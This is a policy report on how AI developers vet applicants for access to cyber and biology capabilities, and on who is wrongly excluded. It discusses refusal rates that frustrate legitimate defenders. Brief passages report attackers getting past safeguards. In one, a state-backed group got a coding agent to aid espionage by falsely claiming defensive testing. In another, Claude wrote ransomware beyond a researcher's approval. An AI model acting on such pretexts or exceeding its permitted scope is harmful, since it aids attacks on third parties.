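# Who is wrongly rejected when access to dual-use capabilities is vetted

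## What vetting does and what counts as a wrongful rejection

Vetting means checking who an applicant is, and what they intend, before giving them access to something that could do harm. Banks do it before they open accounts, governments before they issue visas and export licences, and US regulators before they let a laboratory hold anthrax. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to vet applicants for access to models that can find flaws in software or help with research on viruses. Every such check lets some dangerous applicants through and rejects some harmless ones. The question here is who these harmless applicants are, and whether they come more often from some countries and some kinds of institution than from others.

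Vetting usually controls access to a dual-use capability, meaning an ability, tool or material that serves legitimate work but could also cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who types this probably wants to fix the vulnerabilities, but a thief with a stolen copy of the code can type the same words and get the same list.

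*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of AI tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how easily it spreads between people. Both vaccine developers and people trying to design a worse variant of the virus would want those predictions.

### Why check people at all

The holder of such a capability could give it to everyone. An AI developer would do this by publishing the complete model for anyone to download and run. Carter and Butchello object that a technically able user can then remove the built-in safeguards, and the developer can never take the model back. The holder could instead withhold the capability from everyone, but then defenders lose it too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, overly broad restrictions risk slowing the spread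 of defensive technology, because attackers and defenders both rely on automated searches for software flaws.

Developers also try to judge requests without considering who is making them. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) shows how this can fail, using the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The wording alone doesn't show whether the model should answer. Refusing would fail an immunologist, but answering may help someone who has split a forbidden project into small, innocent-looking questions. Users can explain in the chat why they want to know, but anyone can write such an explanation, and researchers have got past models' filters by claiming they needed the information for legitimate research. Wybitul therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, an institutional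 affiliation or a government certificate.

Proposals for this kind of vetting have existed since at least 2025. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a scheme in which most users get a model that blocks dual-use security requests, while researchers who have proved their identity and standing can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains a similar plan for virologists, with the added advantage that a developer can withdraw access from a user who turns out to be trying to misuse it. Some developers now run such schemes, often called trusted access programmes.

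In this field, "refusal" can mean that a model declines a request from someone who already has an account or that a company rejects an application for access, and the two are easy to confuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models, which refers to declined requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced security requests in which the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% and a specialised version for approved users completed 95.0%. These figures help explain why a defender would want approval, but they cover only requests, so they can't be used to work out how many applicants OpenAI turns away.

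### Four older systems of checks

AI developers are newcomers to this work, and four older systems have a longer record of it.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their customers and judge the risk each one poses, in order to protect the financial system from crime. Each bank decides whom to serve, subject to its legal duties. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites KYC rules as a model for AI developers.

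Visa screening controls entry to a country, and the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* lists espionage and the evasion of export law among the grounds for exclusion. Consular officers at U.S. embassies and consulates have sole authority to approve or deny an application.

Export licensing covers goods, software and technical knowledge that have both military and civilian uses. US law extends it to "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country. Government licensing officers decide whether to grant a license. In the US, this is done mainly by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults other departments.

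Select agent registration controls access to 63 pathogens and toxins, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*. Under US law, only registered laboratories and cleared people may hold them. Two federal agencies, one for human health and one for agriculture, register the laboratories. They also authorise individuals, after the FBI has checked each person against prohibitions in the USA PATRIOT Act.

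### Counting the two mistakes

The holder makes a false rejection when it turns away an applicant who would have used the access legitimately, and a false acceptance when it admits someone who goes on to misuse the access. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate applicants whom the holder turns away. It differs from the refusal rate, the share of all applicants turned away, rightly or wrongly. How the two rates relate depends on the base rate, the share of applicants who would misuse the access if they got it.

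Suppose that 10,000 people apply to use a restricted model, and 10 of them are malicious. Reviewers stop 9 of the 10 and wrongly stop only 5% of the other 9,990 applicants, or about 500 people. Of the roughly 509 people rejected, about 98% meant no harm.

The 98% is the share of rejections that are mistaken. A legitimate applicant in this example still has a 95% chance of getting in.

The same arithmetic applies to lie detector tests for staff in security agencies. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, reviewed these tests in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In its hypothetical workforce of 10,000 with 10 spies, between 95 and 99.5% of the employees who fail the test are innocent, depending on how strictly the examiners set the pass mark. This assumes a test more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be in the field. In another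 of its cases, 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators. To catch 16 of them, the examiners must also flag about 1,600 of the other 9,980, or 16%. By that standard, the 5% in the example above is generous to the reviewers. Reviewing application forms may be more or less accurate than a polygraph, but the Council noted that its conclusions apply to any diagnostic procedure of similar accuracy.

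If reviewers change only the pass mark, they get fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, or the reverse. Only a more accurate check reduces both. The Council found, however, that the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one depends more on the base rate than on either accuracy or the pass mark.

The base rate also means that a high refusal rate does not by itself prove a high false rejection rate. The same reviewers, with the same skill, would refuse more applicants if 4,000 of the 10,000 were malicious.

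| | 10 malicious applicants in 10,000 | 4,000 malicious applicants in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants stopped | 9 | 3,600 |
| False acceptances | 1 | 400 |
| False rejections | about 500 | 300 |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% |
| Refusal rate | about 5% | 39% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | about 98% | about 8% |

The refusal rate has gone from 5% to 39%, and a legitimate applicant is exactly as likely to get in as before.

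This defence of high refusal rates has a limit. If the reviewers refused 39% of the first pool, at most 10 of those 3,900 refusals could be correct, so the false rejection rate would be at least 38.9%. Anyone confident that misuse is rare can therefore infer a good deal from a refusal rate. But the Council held that actual base rates are never known in screening, although they can be roughly bounded.

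The base rate also depends on what counts as misuse. In a security agency, loose talk about classified matters is far more common than spying. Some common reasons for denying a visa have little to do with danger. The U.S. State Department's *Visa Denials* includes among them an incomplete application and a failure to show ties to the home country strong enough to bring the visitor back. Refusing an applicant who would have overstayed is correct under the terms of the visa, even if the same person would have been safe in a virology laboratory. One country's refusal rate may be higher than another's because more of its applicants would overstay, more of them leave out papers, or officers judge them less accurately. The rate alone can't separate these causes, so doing that takes other methods, such as following up the people who were refused.

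An overall false rejection rate can also hide large differences between groups. If five-sixths of the 9,990 legitimate applicants work at well-known institutions, where reviewers wrongly reject 2%, and the rest work at small or new ones, where reviewers wrongly reject 20%, the overall rate is still 5%. These numbers are invented, but the people Carter and Butchello interviewed worry about this pattern. Reviewers cannot see intentions, so they judge risk by a proxy, an easily observed trait such as an e-mail address at an established university. Carter and Butchello write that such measures of legitimacy often favour users at well-resourced institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They base this on interviews and experience with screening in the DNA synthesis industry, and they give no error rates.

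### Four ways to lose access

The counting so far covers only legitimate people who apply and are refused. Refusal after review is the most visible way to lose access because it leaves a record. Reviewers can refuse an applicant without suspecting them of anything. For its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI considers, among other factors, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, so a harmless applicant might be rejected for being of too little use to others. That is also a false rejection by the definition above.

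A categorical exclusion bars a whole group without assessing its members individually. When OpenAI launched a biology model in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could get it, and eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait until September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). A vaccine laboratory in Senegal would have been shut out for those five months without receiving a refusal. The false rejection rate within a barred group is 100%, since every legitimate member loses access, but the number of recorded refusals may well be zero. Some exclusions are less obvious than a list of countries. Wybitul concedes that if a developer requires a biosafety certificate, legitimate researchers in countries whose governments don't issue one are excluded.

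A delayed approval can have the same effect as a refusal. A security team responding to a break-in needs its tools that week, and a speaker can't use a visa that arrives after the conference. Most statistics would record both cases as approvals.

US visas are a partial exception. A consular officer who needs further checks before deciding formally refuses the application under section 221(g) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, and may reverse the refusal later. The State Department's online tracker used to label these cases "Administrative Processing", but a notice in the department's *Rights and Protections for Temporary Workers* explains that the applicants had already been refused. Washington University in St. Louis tells its international students and scholars that a sensitive field of research makes this extra processing more likely. The US refusal figures therefore already include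 some of the delays scientists face, along with cases that only lacked a document.

The last group never applies, because its members expect a refusal or fear the check itself. The National Research Council warned that security agencies could lose good recruits who don't apply because they fear wrongly failing a polygraph. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists may not want to identify themselves to a platform in case their research interests make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

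Legitimate users who decide not to apply aren't counted as rejections, and their absence makes the check look more accurate. In the invented example, about 1,665 legitimate applicants came from small or new institutions and faced a 20% chance of wrongful rejection. If half of them hear about those odds and don't apply, false rejections drop from about 500 to about 333, and the false rejection rate falls from 5% to 3.6%. But the number of legitimate people without access, including those who gave up, rises from about 500 to more than 1,100.

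## How AI developers now decide who gets access

OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and biology. The programmes are new and their rules change from month to month, so a condition that excluded someone in August may no longer apply by November.

Anthropic and OpenAI now take applications, but at first they chose many of the users themselves. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic announced in April 2026 that only a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies would get its new model, Mythos Preview, because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic called this scheme Project Glasswing. OpenAI had started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, security teams that wanted its most permissive models could express interest in an invite-only programme.

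### OpenAI's Daybreak

Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products. On 17 June 2026 OpenAI still tied each level of access to a model. Everyone had GPT‑5.5, vetted defenders had GPT‑5.5 with fewer blocks, and a smaller group had GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for work such as penetration testing, which means trying to break into a client's systems at the client's request. On 10 August OpenAI introduced two tiers instead. Daybreak Blue removes the filters on security requests to the general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, which also refuse less often.

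In August OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. By 30 November it was taking individual applications only for Blue. A few individuals hold Red as an exception, but applicants for it need the backing of a business or enterprise organisation.

OpenAI's August test of advanced security requests gives some idea of what individuals lose by this. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of the requests with Blue access, hardly more than without approval, while Red's specialised model completed nearly all of them. The requests included tasks such as chaining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login, which OpenAI doesn't intend Blue for, so the 2.0% is a poor measure of how well Blue serves someone who analyses malware or checks patches. It is more relevant to a freelance penetration tester, who has the client's permission to attack but can't apply for access beyond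 Blue.

Blue also doesn't help people using the newest models. On 30 November it reduced refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and older general models, but GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards. On GPT‑6 Astra and the GPT‑6.1 models, Blue users got fewer refusals only if they worked in an organisation approved for Red. OpenAI wrote in late November that it was working to extend Blue to Astra. Until then, an individual who has passed every check faces the same safeguards on these models as someone who never applied.

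Even a Red organisation needs separate approval to use GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November, as Johnson reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security set-up first.

An individual who wants Blue goes through these steps, as OpenAI described them on 21 November 2026:

1. The applicant must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
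2. They turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by e-mail or text message, and register at least two other ways to sign in. One of these must be a physical security key, a small device that the owner plugs in or taps. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count.
3. They save recovery keys and sign in again. Anyone who later loses every key and sign-in method may lose the account for good.
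4. They verify their identity.
5. They choose which security key to use for Daybreak and check the result. OpenAI can still refuse someone who has completed every step.

The security key makes it harder for a thief to take over a vetted account, so requiring it probably reduces misuse. The requirement also excludes harmless people who can't easily buy a certified key where they live. OpenAI first told existing users to have a key by 1 September, then moved the deadline to 1 October.

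Some people can't complete the second step. On 28 November OpenAI did not offer Advanced Account Security on accounts that an enterprise manages or that belong to a company's verified domain. A security engineer with such an account can't use it to apply individually, however good their credentials are, and has to persuade their employer to apply. Approved users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as dropping the paid plan or removing their only qualifying key. Fixing the problem doesn't automatically restore access, and OpenAI doesn't promise to approve a new application.

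Organisations go through a different process. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and the work it wants to do, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Governments have their own form. Approved users may only do internal work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. These were the rules on 30 November.

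A company that wants to sell a service built on Daybreak must join a separate partner programme, described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. The participants Axios named in August were all large firms: Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Small organisations often buy their security from outside providers, so if a provider fails to become a partner, its customers may also go without the tool. OpenAI invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software to request subsidised access through an undated form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but doesn't guarantee it.

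Data retention can be another obstacle. Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store what they send to the model. Daybreak approval doesn't include this arrangement, so a firm whose client contracts forbid outside storage has to negotiate it separately or go without access.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for vetted security professionals with three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out their rules. Each tier covers Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic intends to include later models. Unlike Daybreak Blue, the program therefore doesn't confine approved individuals to older models.

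People without approval can still use Anthropic's general models to look for flaws in their own source code, plan defences and fix known problems. The company's filters may interrupt them if they analyse malware or test whether a flaw is exploitable.

An organisation files one application for all its staff. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, apply as individuals. Individual applicants need a paid plan and can get only Defense access. Applicants describe their security work, attest to the security controls their tier requires, and supply details that let Anthropic verify who they are. Anthropic aims to decide, or ask for more information, within seven business days.

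Anthropic places each applicant at the highest tier that the information supports, so applicants don't need to guess which tier will accept them. However, this makes wrongful rejections harder to count. A penetration testing firm that needs Red Team access but receives Defense access would probably count as an approval, even if reviewers had underrated it.

Anthropic gives five kinds of reason for turning an organisation away:

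- Its main business may fall outside defence.
- Anthropic may be unable to confirm who it is and what it does.
- It may operate in a risky environment. Anthropic considers local law and regulation, the risk that someone diverts the capability elsewhere, and the risk that access "could be compelled", for instance by a government.
- It may primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, in which case Anthropic is more cautious because they might repurpose the capability.
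- It may not meet the requirements of the tier, which rise with the level of access.

Anthropic can reject an honest organisation for the second reason just because the organisation is new or has few public records. For the third, the company can reject an organisation because of the government it operates under, even if nobody suspects its staff. Anthropic doesn't publish how it weighs these reasons against each other.

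The US government helps review every organisation that applies for Specialized access. The companies that Anthropic had already picked for Project Glasswing move into this tier without new approval for current models, while new applicants must pass an in-depth review. Anthropic wrote in October that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

The Cyber Verification Program normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for certain Claude models can keep it. Anthropic plans a system that lets eligible organisations hold the data in cloud storage they control, but it wasn't yet available in October. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, didn't support human review of automated warnings, so only customers with an exemption could use the programme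 there. An equally trustworthy customer without one had to get Claude another way.

By 15 December 2026, users with Defense access must also adopt a sign-in method that resists phishing and stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to a model.

Firms that use the model to serve clients must submit a further application for each service. Under Anthropic's October rules, firms could apply if their own staff ran the model and customers received only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. Companies that wanted to sell a scanner or other tool built on the model could register interest, but Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing their applications.

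### GPT-Rosalind and OpenAI's other biology tier

Individuals cannot get access on their own to GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. As of 28 November 2026, an organisation needed an Enterprise or Business agreement to apply, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Labs at US universities could instead use a separate Rosalind Academic Plan.

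OpenAI gives approved organisations one of two tiers of access. Discovery supports everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology, and a limited set of organisations in that tier also get the newest model, GPT‑6 Rosalind Research. A Discovery user who wants Research access goes through another review.

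Someone with authority to represent the organisation applies to OpenAI, verifies the organisation and explains the intended research. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator must accept the terms and activate access. At a university, approval for one lab doesn't extend to other labs, even if they share an e-mail domain.

OpenAI's criteria depend a good deal on how an institution is run. In the *Request access* form it was using on 27 July 2026, OpenAI asked for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, a person accountable for safety, and enterprise-grade security. The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check. A pharmaceutical company already has departments for most of this, while a four-person start-up studying the same protein may have to set them up just to apply.

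OpenAI has a separate tier for organisations that want to do biology with its general models. Its terms, set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* (27 June 2026), are similar. Applicants must have channels for reporting misconduct, baseline controls on insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Their research must fit their institution's mission, and they must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover certain costs if someone sues OpenAI over use that breaks the terms, unless they are government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing to this. These conditions give OpenAI someone to hold responsible when something goes wrong, but amateur biologists and unaffiliated scientists can't meet them, whatever their intentions.

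### Rules that depend on country

Neither company names a barred country in the rules of these programmes. OpenAI said on 28 November that Daybreak "isn't available in every region" and that it might add more. It said it couldn't approve accounts in the missing regions under its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements, which excludes everyone there. OpenAI doesn't explain further, but in some places the obstacle may be the identity check itself rather than a judgement about the people who live there.

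Anthropic's rules leave more room for judgement. Under its concern about local law and compelled access, reviewers can approve one organisation in a country and reject another, but they can also reject nearly every organisation there without announcing a ban. Outsiders would need figures on applications and decisions to tell which policy reviewers were following.

Governments can impose a country rule at short notice. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

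GPT‑Rosalind was limited to organisations in the US until September. Organisations elsewhere can now apply, but as of 28 November the academic plan, which includes free seats, was still only for US universities. A university lab in Toronto or Nairobi can get access only if its university arranges and pays for an institutional agreement with OpenAI, which a US lab doesn't need.

The table shows who couldn't get access under each set of rules. "None named" means the programme's rules listed no barred countries, but applicants from some countries may still have had no chance.

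| Programme and tier | Date of rules | Ineligible by country | Ineligible by institution | Ineligible individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | 28–30 November 2026 | Everyone in some unnamed regions | No type barred outright | Under-18s; people without a paid plan or security key |
| Daybreak Red | 28–30 November 2026 | Everyone in some unnamed regions | All except approved business and enterprise organisations | All, with rare exceptions |
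| Cyber Verification Program, Defense | October 2026 | None named; legal environment considered | Possibly those whose main business isn't defence | People without a paid plan |
| Cyber Verification Program, Red Team | October 2026 | None named; legal environment considered | As for Defense, with stricter requirements | All |
| Cyber Verification Program, Specialized | October 2026 | None named; US government joins the review | As for Defense, with the strictest requirements | All |
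| GPT‑Rosalind, institutional route | 28 November 2026 | None named | Those without an Enterprise or Business agreement | All |
| GPT‑Rosalind, academic plan | 28 November 2026 | Labs outside the US | Everything except university labs | All who apply without a lab |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | 27 June 2026 | None named | Those without the required controls | All |

Individuals fare worst in this table. Six of the eight rows exclude them more or less completely, and the other two are the lowest cybersecurity tiers. The companies wrote these exclusions into the rules, so a more careful reviewer wouldn't help.

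### The access OpenAI removed in August 2026

The recorded errors also affect individuals. On 19 August 2026, users began reporting on OpenAI's forum that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user wrote that they had passed verification on 11 August and lost access eight days later. Another said they had had access for only one day. Someone replying on OpenAI's behalf attributed the problem to a technical issue and said that "a limited set of users" would have to verify themselves again.

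By 20 August, OpenAI had repeated the admission in its help pages, writing that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and that "this was our error". The wording doesn't make clear what the fault was. It may have excluded people who had properly passed. It may also have admitted people who hadn't, in which case some of the removals corrected false acceptances. OpenAI didn't restore anyone's access automatically. Affected users had to reapply under the requirements then in force, with no guarantee of approval.

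The second check also failed for some of them. One forum user wrote that Persona, the identity-checking service OpenAI used, had accepted their ID, but that OpenAI's process marked every attempt as failed and locked them out after the third. One part of the system still listed another user as eligible while the verification step rejected them.

The fullest account is the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), whose author had used Blue for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that a technical fault had ended this access and told the user to reapply, but the new check found the user ineligible. Staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. The user reported no change to the account or subscription. If that is right and the requirements also stayed the same, one of OpenAI's two decisions must have been wrong,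 but OpenAI may have tightened the requirements in between.

On 20 August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By 28 November, it let people try again if the process offered another attempt. Support staff still couldn't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it, so a rejected applicant had little chance of finding out what to correct.

These posts show that errors happen, but not how often, because people whose access works have little reason to write in such a thread and OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts the "limited set" contained. The posts also reveal little about who was affected. Few posters mention a country or an employer, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a particular user was harmless.

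### Approved and still without access

Approval doesn't always lead to use, because the applicant's own institution may also have to agree. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) studies this problem in programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. Most of these programmes provide credits or seats rather than restricted capabilities, but one is Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, a vetting scheme for biology.

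Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met preset criteria, such as naming academic or nonprofit researchers as their audience. Two AI-assisted readings, done independently, covered the same ten questions about each programme. Lavinda expected to find many hidden conditions that only an institution could meet, but both readings found only three across all ten programmes.

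The openly stated conditions were more important. Nine programmes stated who was eligible, and five of them admitted only certain types of institution. Both readings produced the same five, so this is one of the study's firmest results. These five programmes exclude researchers at other types of institution before anyone looks at their work.

The terms were vaguer about what happens after approval. Six programmes didn't state how long access lasts. Eight programmes in one reading, and nine in the other, didn't make clear that a successful applicant could start the intended work without further action by their institution. Lavinda's counts include unclear cases as well as actual obstacles, and the classifications matched across the two readings for only five of the ten programmes. The counts therefore don't show that 80 or 90% of programmes block researchers after admitting them.

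Lavinda also followed one case as the researcher in charge. A provider had awarded 25 seats to a scientific team at a US university. The university's policy was that staff should contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the seats with public scientific data. The system created a ticket, but the university had not answered after 18 days, nor by the time of publication.

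One case shows that this can happen but not how often, and the university may have had good reasons for taking its time. Still, the provider could count the seats as awarded while the team waited. Lavinda argues that universities with established contracts, security reviews and AI offices can probably put an award to use routinely, while at others the first researcher has to find out who can approve it. The study didn't compare universities, so this is a plausible guess. If it is right, researchers at less organised institutions can lose access even when the developer treats every applicant alike.

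### The missing figures

OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures for applications, approvals or refusals by country or type of institution in their rules and announcements for Daybreak, the Cyber Verification Program and GPT‑Rosalind. Seven of the ten academic programmes that Lavinda examined reported nothing about use or results, although some of these gave the number of awards made or organisations admitted. Lavinda proposes that programmes track how many awards lead to use, how long that takes and whether the work continues. This information would be useful, but it would cover only applicants who were accepted.

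The companies presumably hold much of the missing data, since applicants tell them their identity and organisation. If the companies published a table of decisions by country and type of institution, outsiders could calculate refusal rates, though not yet false rejection rates.

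## Four views on whom AI vetting should turn away

Because the companies publish no figures on applications and refusals, people argue about AI vetting from principle and from a few well-known incidents. They disagree about whether to bar whole groups, whether proof of identity should be enough, whether a developer owes anything to the people it wrongly rejects, and whether identity should matter at all. Few people hold only one of these views, and OpenAI and Anthropic both act on a mixture.

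### Strict vetting

The case for strict vetting rests on the worst harms a model could cause. Google DeepMind's paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, deals with "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Developers can't wait for such an incident before tightening the rules, so they have to prepare before there is clear evidence that a model could cause one. The paper treats biological attacks as especially hard to defend against, because pathogens spread, attackers have the advantage, and the barrier to entry is relatively low.

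When the possible harm is that large, preventing one misuse can justify many false rejections. In the earlier pool of 10,000 applicants, 10 are malicious. Rejecting everyone prevents 10 misuses but denies access to 9,990 legitimate applicants, so it is worthwhile if one misuse does more harm than 999 legitimate users do good. That is unlikely for a model that only writes better scam e-mails, but quite possible for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

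Reviewers also have trouble checking applicants' claims, particularly when the applicants are abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group got Anthropic's coding agent to help by falsely claiming that the work was defensive security testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. A similar group could make the same claim on an application form, and a state could presumably support it with a real company and real passports.

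Google DeepMind's paper suggests borrowing vetting methods from banks. A developer could ask for government-issued ID, check terrorist lists and news coverage, and look through the applicant's past queries. Banks go further with customers who have ties to high-risk countries, for example by demanding a full list of an organisation's owners. They also treat an internet address in such a country as a warning sign. The paper notes that a developer relying on this sign might have to prohibit VPNs, which hide a user's location. If developers adopted these extra checks, a scientist in one of these countries would face more scrutiny than an equally qualified colleague elsewhere.

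The best argument for a group rule is that an applicant's country determines who else could end up using the model, however honest the applicant is. If a government can order a laboratory to hand over its access, the director's good intentions don't help much. Anthropic already lists compelled access among its reasons for rejecting an organisation. But this argument supports a rule based on where an organisation operates better than one based on nationality.

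Other proposals tie access to capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would open learning tools to anonymous users, research tools to registered users, and the most capable systems only to vetted organisations with approved purposes. It also warns against locking down harmless systems because of worries about frontier ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies similar reasoning to computing power. Cloud companies would check customers against global watchlists and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified. The paper cites a US Commerce Department proposal to make cloud companies vet their foreign users, which would make nationality part of the check.

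The US government went much further in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Kahn, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the US and even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, including businesses and government users in allied countries. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

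Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. If that was the reason, a nationality rule was poorly suited to the problem, since an American could use the same method.

Google DeepMind's paper proposes a much less restrictive approach, with extra checks on high-risk applicants. It aims to block only misuse, so that legitimate users keep the benefits, and recommends a careful cost-benefit analysis where safety measures would limit those benefits. Its premises alone don't justify a ban on foreigners. If one misuse outweighs 999 lost users, that is true whatever their nationality, so the same reasoning would justify barring Americans too. To admit one group and bar another, a developer needs some reason to think that the barred group misuses access more often, is easier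 for a government to coerce, or is harder to check.

### Wide access through identity checks

OpenAI has made the most public case for giving access to a large number of people whose identity it has checked. In February 2026 it wrote that many models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's approval. It therefore wanted defenders to adopt the new tools quickly. It also conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered people working in good faith.

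When OpenAI released GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

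An identity check appeals to people who think this way because every applicant must meet the same requirement. Reviewers judging whether a company seems reputable will probably prefer companies they have heard of. A passport check, in principle, gives the same result for an unknown freelancer as for a bank's head of security.

Wybitul has worked out how such a system might operate:

1. The developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, and choose a form of verification for each category.
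2. When the model produces an answer, a classifier works out which category it belongs to.
3. The system checks whether the user has the right credential.
4. If not, it can refuse and tell the user which credential they need.

In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An ID check through an existing commercial service costs less than $2 per user.

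Wybitul argues that verification can be a pure gain. If the developer requires it only for requests the model would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or get verified. The argument fails if the developer also requires verification for questions the model used to answer without it. Wybitul accepts that this would burden users, but expects the burden to be small in biology, where even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only an estimated 0.85% of all queries. That is a share of queries, though, and virologists and others who work on infectious disease presumably ask a large part of them, so much of the burden would fall on these researchers.

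The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders who are denied access become steadily easier to attack, because attackers can use open models, steal restricted ones or build their own. The paper's key principle is that developers should give defenders an advantage even when access is most restricted.

But *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers choose defenders by how much other people depend on them and how securely they can handle the tool. In its example of a potentially high-risk system, infrastructure companies, security providers and software suppliers could get access, while small businesses and the general public could not. This order makes sense because a supplier that repairs its software protects all its customers, but it excludes small firms that have done nothing wrong and could prove it.

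OpenAI's first participants were not very varied either. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It named 17 companies that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, such as Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and most of the others were large technology or security companies. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work, and the first four recipients were specialist security firms. The list of participants is narrower than Matin's remark would suggest, but it doesn't show whom OpenAI refused, and a cautious company might reasonably start with firms that are easy to verify.

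A passport is also weak evidence of what its owner will do. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) is a security researcher's account of getting into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program a few days after applying in April. The approval did not cover writing ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, but Claude wrote some anyway. The researcher compared the programme to know-your-customer (KYC) rules and concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust". The researcher was testing the limits rather than attacking anyone, and Anthropic has since replaced that version of the programme. Wybitul's answer to this kind of problem is that simple ID checks work mainly by deterrence, because they leave a trail for investigators to follow after an incident.

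### Vetting with equal treatment

Another view is that checks are acceptable only if the developer measures how often it wrongly rejects people from each group and gives those rejected a way to correct the mistake. Few people writing about AI in 2025 and 2026 seem to have defended this position in full, though others may well hold it. The published arguments mostly cover parts of it.

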